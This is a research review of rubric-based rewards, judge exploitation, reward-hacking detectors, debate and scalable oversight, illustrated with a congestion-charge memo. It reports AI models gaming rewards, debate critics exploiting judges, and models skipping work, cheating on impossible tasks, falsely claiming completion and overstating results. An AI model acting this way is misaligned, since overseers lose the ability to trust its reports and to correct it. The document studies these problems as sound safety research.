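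After each stage of training, MetaRubric shifts weight towards the kinds of criteria that the model fails most often and rewrites unclear criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" could become "asks for the patient's location". A revision must improve agreement with a reference panel and preserve the original requirement. Unlike DR Tulu, MetaRubric can't add criteria as the rubric changes. If the memo's rubric had no criterion on causal reasoning, it would still have none after training.

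On PubMedQA, which asks yes-no-maybe questions about medical research, MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 points. Experts supplied the correct answers, so the gain doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. But the training rubrics included the correct answers to the training questions, and other training algorithms came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric. On HealthBench-Hard, another algorithm slightly outscored MetaRubric with one of the three models. Fan and Yoon trained each version only once.

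The revised rubric helped little by itself. When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh model on the final version, it scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 8.8 before training and 13.0 for the full method. Ordinary GRPO with an unrevised rubric reached 10.6. The revisions may have suited the errors the model made at a particular stage rather than describing good answers better. If so, a developer would have to repeat the process for each new model.

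For some criteria, a program can give the verdict instead of the judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method, called RLR³, to questions about images. For each criterion with a definite answer, a model extracts the relevant value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model never sees the correct value, because it might copy that value even when the response doesn't contain it. For the congestion memo, a model could extract the revenue figure and a program could compare it with the MTA's accounts.

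A judge handles the remaining criteria without seeing the image, so that it can't work out the answer itself and credit the response for it. Yu and colleagues tested these limits on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately flawed ones:

| Set-up | Ordinary responses judged correctly | False credit when the final answer was missing | False credit for responses built to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
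| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| No limits on what the model sees | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No checking program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

The set-ups look equally good on ordinary responses, so a standard accuracy test would not reveal the difference. Training is more demanding than such a test because it reinforces whatever earns false credit. Even the full method gave credit to 18% of the responses designed to get false credit.

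RLR³ also changes how criterion scores are combined. A response that fails any essential criterion scores zero overall, so Memo B would score zero if the recommendation were essential. This makes a judge's mistakes much more damaging. If the judge had an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each of three essential criteria, 14% of memos that met all three would score zero.

Across 15 sets of image questions, models trained with RLR³ scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than models trained with rewards based only on the final answer. Most of those questions have known answers, so the result is weak evidence about memos, where a program can check a revenue figure but not the recommendation.

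### Hiding criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* tests a defence against false credit that needs no extra calls to the judge. At each training step, a program ignores a random share of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, when it calculates the reward. All drafts for one request are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A stock phrase that wrongly earns credit on one criterion then adds to the reward only when that criterion is kept.

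The researchers trained models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark their answers to other questions. These are the stronger judge's scores for the largest model:

| | Medicine, best score | Medicine, late average | Science, best score | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
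| Half the criteria hidden | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have gained 17 points over its late average, while hiding criteria gained 7. But finding that point requires a trustworthy measure, and the stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge. Developers can also combine the two remedies.

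The smaller gains may be due to chance. For the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, hiding half the criteria beat the full rubric by 3.0 points, but a repeat run finished 0.1 points below the full rubric. Most other settings had only one run.

Many rubrics contain overlapping criteria, which makes hiding criteria at random less effective. One medical rubric with 16 criteria had three about how rare an elbow injury becomes after the age of five. Hiding eight criteria at random removes all three only one time in ten. Hiding similar criteria together added another 0.8 to 2.8 points, though the 2.8-point gain was measured against the weaker of the two repeated runs.

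Randomly hiding criteria doesn't correct the rubric's priorities. There are 20 ways to keep three of the congestion memo's six criteria. Memo B would outscore Memo D in 10 of them, lose in 7 and tie in 3. On average, Memo B would still get the higher reward, even though it makes no recommendation.

### Detecting the problem in time to stop

Researchers can also use Wang and colleagues' experiments with planted biases to test detectors. Because the bonus in their testbed, CHERRL, is known, researchers can establish roughly when a model begins to exploit it. Exploitation starts at the first training step where both the bonus's share of the reward and the number of high-scoring answers with the planted feature exceed fixed thresholds.

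The team's detector, RHDA, is an AI agent that sees the requests, rubrics, answers and overall scores, but not the planted bonus. It compares early and late answers, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often it appears and searches for the point where it began to spread. Across six runs, its estimates of that point were off by an average of 20 steps, compared with 33 to 70 for general-purpose coding agents. RHDA cost about five cents per run, while an agent using Claude Opus cost $1.56.

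All six runs contained hacking, so the test cannot measure the false-alarm rate. The planted features, such as self-praise, are also visible in the output, whereas a gradual loss of careful reasoning might not be.

A warning is useful only if the developer acts on it, for example by returning to an earlier version of the model or changing the reward. Weakening the bias may not be enough. When Wang and colleagues cut one bonus from 1.0 to 0.3, the model still exploited it, but starting at step 133 instead of step 70. Stopping early also has limits, because output quality can fall quickly. In a repeat of the ProRubric experiment, appropriateness under summed criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

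### Which gains people have confirmed

None of these results comes from people comparing answers from models trained with and without a remedy. Some use criteria that people wrote or questions with known answers, which makes them more independent but doesn't show that readers would prefer the new answers.

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Support from people or known answers | Support from models only |
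|---|---|---|---|
| ProRubric | Aggregation, and some missing criteria through failure clauses | Higher MedQA accuracy than summed criteria (65.1% against 62.6%) | Gains in coverage and appropriateness, marked against physicians' criteria |
| One added criterion on appropriateness | Missing criteria | None for the gain itself | Gain in appropriateness, marked against physicians' criteria |
| MetaRubric | Judge error, including errors caused by vague criteria | Higher accuracy on PubMedQA | Gains on open-ended medical questions |
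| RLR³ | Judge error, and aggregation through essential criteria | Higher accuracy on image questions, most with known answers | Reduction in false credit |
| Rubric Dropout | Judge error | None for the gain itself | All gains in answer quality |
| RHDA | Detects exploitation of a judge's bias but doesn't fix it | Five of the study's authors checked whether the planted shortcuts were visible in 120 answers | Accuracy of its estimates, measured against start dates that rest partly on a model's decisions about which answers earn the bonus |

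ProRubric compares its main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with physicians, using existing verdicts from HealthBench. On a measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, the judge's agreement with a physician was 0.62, while physicians' average agreement with one another was 0.65, so it is a reasonable substitute for many of the verdicts. It did worst on criteria about complex responses, where its agreement was 0.45, compared with 0.57 among physicians. Grading a policy memo is likely to need the same kind of judgement.

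## What can be done when experts cannot tell good work from bad?

If experts share a mistake, a model trained on their ratings will learn it, and other experts won't notice. Researchers at the AI Security Institute argue that shared mistakes like this could lead to a large body of convincing research that supports a false conclusion. Others are more hopeful, mainly because people can check a lot of research by experiment. Developers can train models on easier work, have models criticise each other, or wait and score forecasts against outcomes. In one recent experiment, debate between models reduced reward hacking, but only on mathematics problems. No method yet gives a reliable score for a recommendation or a 20-year forecast.

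### How convincing reports could add up to a false conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues are particularly worried about reports that estimate, before a company releases a powerful AI system, the probability that it is "scheming", which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Nobody can safely release the system to find out, so researchers have to combine many indirect results, such as tests of honesty, into one estimate, much as the congestion memo combines traffic studies and revenue figures. Some developers plan to have AI agents do a growing share of this research.

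The argument has four premises:

1. Some of the work is hard to supervise, so reviewers misjudge it in consistent ways.
2. Training on reviewers' approval removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they miss.
3. Errors in different reports are correlated, because the agents share training data and methods and the reviewers share biases.
4. Anyone who combines the reports as if they were independent will be too confident in the conclusion.

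All of this can happen even if an agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues think AI safety can't rely on this, because an overly optimistic estimate could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

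### Do the premises hold?

The evidence for the first premise is mostly historical, since agreement between experts can't reveal a mistake they share. Whole fields have made such mistakes. Physicists, for example, believed in the aether, but they corrected that mistake once they had the right experiments.

The second premise is true in a limited sense. Suppose a draft memo has eight obvious errors and two subtle ones, and training removes 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. On average, 0.8 obvious errors and 1.8 subtle ones remain. The memo is much better, but about 70% of its remaining errors are subtle, and the next reviewer will probably miss those too.

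Training makes the work worse only if it also creates new subtle errors, for example by rewarding arguments that merely sound right. Wen and colleagues' experiment was the best-known evidence that training on human approval does this, but it was flawed, so the question remains open.

Some direct evidence on the third premise comes from peer review. In Kim and colleagues' study, AI reviewers from different companies made the same criticism far more often than human reviewers did, so using several companies' models may not make their errors independent. But most of the shared criticisms were correct, and models that agree on correct points don't necessarily share mistakes.

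A calculation shows how much the fourth premise could matter. Suppose ten reports all conclude a congestion charge would help the city's economy over 20 years. Each report is right 90% of the time, and the mayor initially thinks the charge is as likely to help as not. If the reports are independent, the odds that the charge would help are 9^10 to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1.

Now suppose all ten reports rely on the same economic model, and there is a 10% chance that this model gives a favourable answer whatever the truth is. If the model is sound, the reports are as accurate and independent as before. The probability of ten favourable reports is then:

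- if the charge would help: 0.9 × 0.9^10 + 0.1 = 0.41
- if it would not: 0.9 × 0.1^10 + 0.1 = 0.10

The odds fall to about 4 to 1, a probability of 81%. More agreeing reports would weaken the case. If 50 reports all agreed, the probability would be only 51%, because 50 reports with independent 10% error rates would almost never be unanimous. Their agreement would suggest that the shared model was broken.

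An analyst who knows about the shared model can make this correction. Bowkis and colleagues note that engineers already use networks of probabilities to map how pieces of safety evidence depend on one another. The difficulty is shared assumptions that nobody has identified. Reading only a few key reports would simplify the calculation, but the reader would then have to trust the agent that chose them.

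The argument applies less strongly to a congestion charge than to a dangerous AI system or a decision that is hard to reverse, such as building a tunnel, because a city can cancel a charge that fails.

### The case for optimism

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, accepts that judging the work is a serious problem but thinks it varies a lot between kinds of research. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend.) He describes three kinds of work, which differ in how people judge them:

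- **Number-go-up** work aims to improve a clear measurement, such as a model's error rate.
- **Normal science** requires judgement about whether an experiment is sound and what it means, but researchers can test their ideas against new data or check the mathematics.
- **Conceptual research** offers little to test, so people have to rely on thinking about it. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy, futurism and some political debate.

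Carlsmith argues that people have a good record of judging normal science and a much weaker record of judging conceptual research. A lot of alignment research is normal science, so he would automate that part first. The automated researchers could then run many experiments on how to judge the rest, such as tests of which forms of AI debate help people reach correct answers.

He also points out that people can judge both a piece of work and how someone produced it. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still ask who wrote it and who reviewed it. For an AI model, the equivalent is to study how it behaves on tasks that people can check and whether that behaviour carries over to other tasks.

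Policy analysis fits this scheme only partly. Anyone can check revenue and traffic counts. The causal claims are closer to normal science, although Carlsmith notes that economists often can't run controlled experiments and must use whatever data exist. The recommendation belongs with political debate, where he is least optimistic.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) draws on his work at Anthropic to argue that alignment increasingly looks solvable. In the company's main test, one AI agent tries to provoke another model into misbehaving, and a third model judges the result. Claude models improved substantially on this test between May and November 2025, and simple changes to training often fixed specific faults. Leike calls the test very imperfect, and its judge could share the weaknesses of other model judges.

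Leike also thinks the goal is easier than it sounds, because developers only need an AI researcher about as good as they are, whose work they can still read. That researcher can then take on the harder problem of making a superhuman system safe. If the AI researcher has poor judgement about what to study, it can try many ideas, discard the uninteresting results and repeat the promising experiments.

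But Leike admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks the team has labels for don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so methods that rely on it don't help.

Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, challenged Leike on this point. In *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, he argues that science is trustworthy because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and that this would be lost if copies of one model did the research. He adds that almost every task involves fuzzy judgement. Even an agent that is only writing code decides what to plot and which patterns to report, and checking every such choice is impractical.

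Leike replied that most of these choices don't matter much, and that people will keep reviewing the important results for some time and can correct shared errors as they find them. Leike expects reviewers to understand a human-level AI researcher because it works in their own field. This reply works for errors that people can find, but Bowkis and colleagues are worried about errors that experts miss even in their own field.

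### How agents report their own research

The errors researchers have documented so far are ones a careful person could find. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects. The models often skipped the harder parts of a task and then presented it as finished, with a long list of what they had done. When he asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically answered right away that they hadn't.

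Adding an AI reviewer helped only partly. Reviewers were sometimes convinced by the reports that the work had succeeded, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs with cheating got less done but looked better, so reviewers' ratings could be a poor measure of progress.

This is mainly one researcher's experience, with models that have since been replaced, on tasks harder than most people's. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problem would be much smaller within a year on work like his. But he thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work. Developers' own tests found similar behaviour under pressure. According to Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had completed the task in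 29% of samples.

Two other tests compared agents' research with work that people had already done. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had first worked on the questions rejected both results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results.

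These studies show that an agent's own account of its work is weak evidence, which is a problem for a mayor who has only the memo. They don't show that agents make errors no expert can detect, because in each case someone knew enough to tell that the report was misleading.

### Training on easier work

If nobody can reliably score a task, a developer can train a model on a similar task that people can score and hope the skill carries over. Carlsmith describes a way to test this. Suppose people can judge answers to physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. The developer trains a model on level 1 and tests it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on level 3.

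For policy analysis, level 1 could be forecasting next month's traffic, level 2 next year's revenue, and level 3 the effect on the city's economy over 20 years. A model that learned from monthly counts and then forecast annual revenue well would deserve somewhat more trust on the 20-year question. But the step from one year to 20 differs from the step from one month to one year, because over 20 years firms move and people change where they live, and a month of traffic data contains almost no information about either.

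Bowkis and colleagues make a related objection, using the example of a model that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it will then design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model has learned to predict the wrong thing, and nobody can tell from its score. Checking whether the skill carried over to designing tests requires a way to judge that harder task, which the developer lacked to begin with.

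Bowkis and colleagues think models probably write well because people can judge prose fairly well, so developers trained models directly on similar writing. They consider this explanation simpler than the one some people give, that training on checkable tasks is enough. Yin and colleagues' experiment fits the simpler explanation, because training on chat improved a small model's chat answers much more than training on mathematics did. But people can judge chat answers, so the experiment doesn't test the hardest case, in which even experts can't tell good work from bad.

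A fairer test would use finished research that the model hasn't seen. Researchers could train models on different easy tasks and compare how well each model judges which research directions succeeded. Older models would allow more test cases, because more research has come out since their training ended, but the results might not apply to newer models.

### Having models criticise each other

Another approach is to make the judge's job easier. A judge who can't assess a whole memo may be able to assess one claim in it. In *RLAC*, a critic picks out the claim to check. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue before a judge and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a true position is easier to defend than a false one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an early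 success. Training models to debate made the judge's decisions more accurate, while training a single model to persuade did not.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate also makes the reward harder to exploit during reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The Google DeepMind team trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems had known correct answers, but the team used them only to measure the results.

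Each debate has three steps:

1. A player called Alice solves the problem.
2. A player called Bob criticises the solution. The same model plays both parts.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. If six votes favour Alice, Alice's reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.

After training, only Alice's first answer matters to users. Kenton and colleagues compared this with training Alice on the judge's votes alone and with training on the correct answers:

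| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The usual summary of such a result is the share of the gap that the method closes:

gap recovered = (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

Two percentage points is a small gain, but the difference after the peak matters more. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, whereas debate kept accuracy close to its peak for much longer. A developer training a model on policy memos has no answer key to show when to stop, so a method that holds its gains is more useful than one with a slightly higher peak. When the team used an even weaker judge, the model exploited it sooner, but letting Alice reply to Bob made up for this.

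Debate also gave the critic a chance to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew longer and won almost every time. The team had to limit them to 150 words, which may also have prevented some useful explanations. Even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw", according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post on the same work, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

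*Research update* reports a more serious version of this problem from a separate project. A model trained on easier mathematics problems wrote better solutions under debate than when it faced a weak judge alone. But the critic learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In longer debates, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then denounced it in its final turn, when nobody could reply. The results come from one training run per method. Kenton and colleagues think their own test is more realistic because their problems were still hard for the model at the start.

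Having someone look for faults may matter more than the debate that follows. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that, without any training, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing later replies made almost no difference. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, more rounds protected against exploitation of the judge, but making the critic stronger added little. In a follow-up to that result, Pfau found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary criticisms helped a lot, while picking the most damaging criticism usually didn't. For the congestion memo, this suggests collecting several independent criticisms before trying to train a ruthless critic.

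This would help only partly with the memo. A critic could point out that the comparison city opened a rail line in the same year as its charge, and the judge could look that up. If the critic finds no fault, the judge learns much less, because the critic may have missed the same problems as the author. And the judge cannot settle a dispute over how much a commuter's $9 should count by checking a fact. Brown-Cohen and Kenton list fuzzy tasks as future work.

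Breaking the judgement into parts has similar limits. Bowkis and colleagues note that some parts will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant one city's experience is to another. Someone then has to combine the answers, and existing methods don't handle correlated errors well. They suggest testing these methods on work that specialists can judge and other people can't. For example, city officials could assess memos with the help of an AI debate, and their verdicts could be checked against those of transport economists. That would show whether debate can help laypeople judge as well as experts, but not whether it can correct the experts.

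### Waiting for the outcome

Checking experts' judgments against later outcomes can reveal errors that a whole profession shares. For example, the scores that reviewers gave accepted NeurIPS papers barely correlated with the papers' later citations. Measuring how much the reviewers agreed with each other would not have revealed this. A policy memo can be tested in the same way if it forecasts the probability of specific events by specific dates.

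The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is a common way to mark such forecasts:

Brier score = average of (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a memo from 2024 had made three forecasts about the first year of New York's charge:

| Forecast | Probability given | Did it happen, on the MTA's figures? | Squared error |
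|---|---|---|---|
| Net revenue will reach $500 million | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Truck traffic on the Cross-Bronx Expressway will rise | 70% | No | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| Weekday traffic in the zone will be faster than in 2024 | 60% | Yes | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.69 / 3 = 0.23** |

This memo scored only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have received for putting every forecast at 50%. The forecast about trucks accounts for most of the error. If that forecast had been 30%, the score would have been 0.10. Three forecasts are far too few to tell skill from luck.

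This score has an advantage over approval as a reward, because exaggerating makes the expected score worse. An author who believes that an event has a 70% chance and says so can expect a squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Claiming certainty would raise the expected error to 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30, though a reader may well prefer the confident memo.

The obvious drawback of waiting for outcomes is the delay. A 20-year forecast made in 2026 can't be checked until 2046, long after developers have replaced the model that wrote it. Testing a model on past decisions avoids the wait, as long as the outcomes aren't in its training data. This works for forecasts of next year's revenue, but testing forecasts of 20-year effects would require decisions made before 2006, and a recent model's training data probably includes their outcomes.

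If a model trained on Brier scores chooses which forecasts to make, it can fill its memos with safe ones, such as a 99% chance that the city will still have buses next year, so someone else should set the questions. Even then, the score covers only the parts of a memo that can be turned into forecasts. It leaves out the weight given to poorer drivers and the quality of the reasoning, since a bad argument can still lead to a correct forecast.

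Alternatives that nobody observes are even harder to judge. The memo has to compare the city's future with and without the charge, but only one will happen. If the memo persuades the mayor to reject a charge that would have worked, nobody can check its revenue forecast against actual revenue, and the bad advice never gets a bad score. A temporary trial would provide part of the comparison, since officials could measure traffic before, during and after it. But they would learn little from it about where firms and families settle over 20 years, because few would move for a charge that might end in six months.
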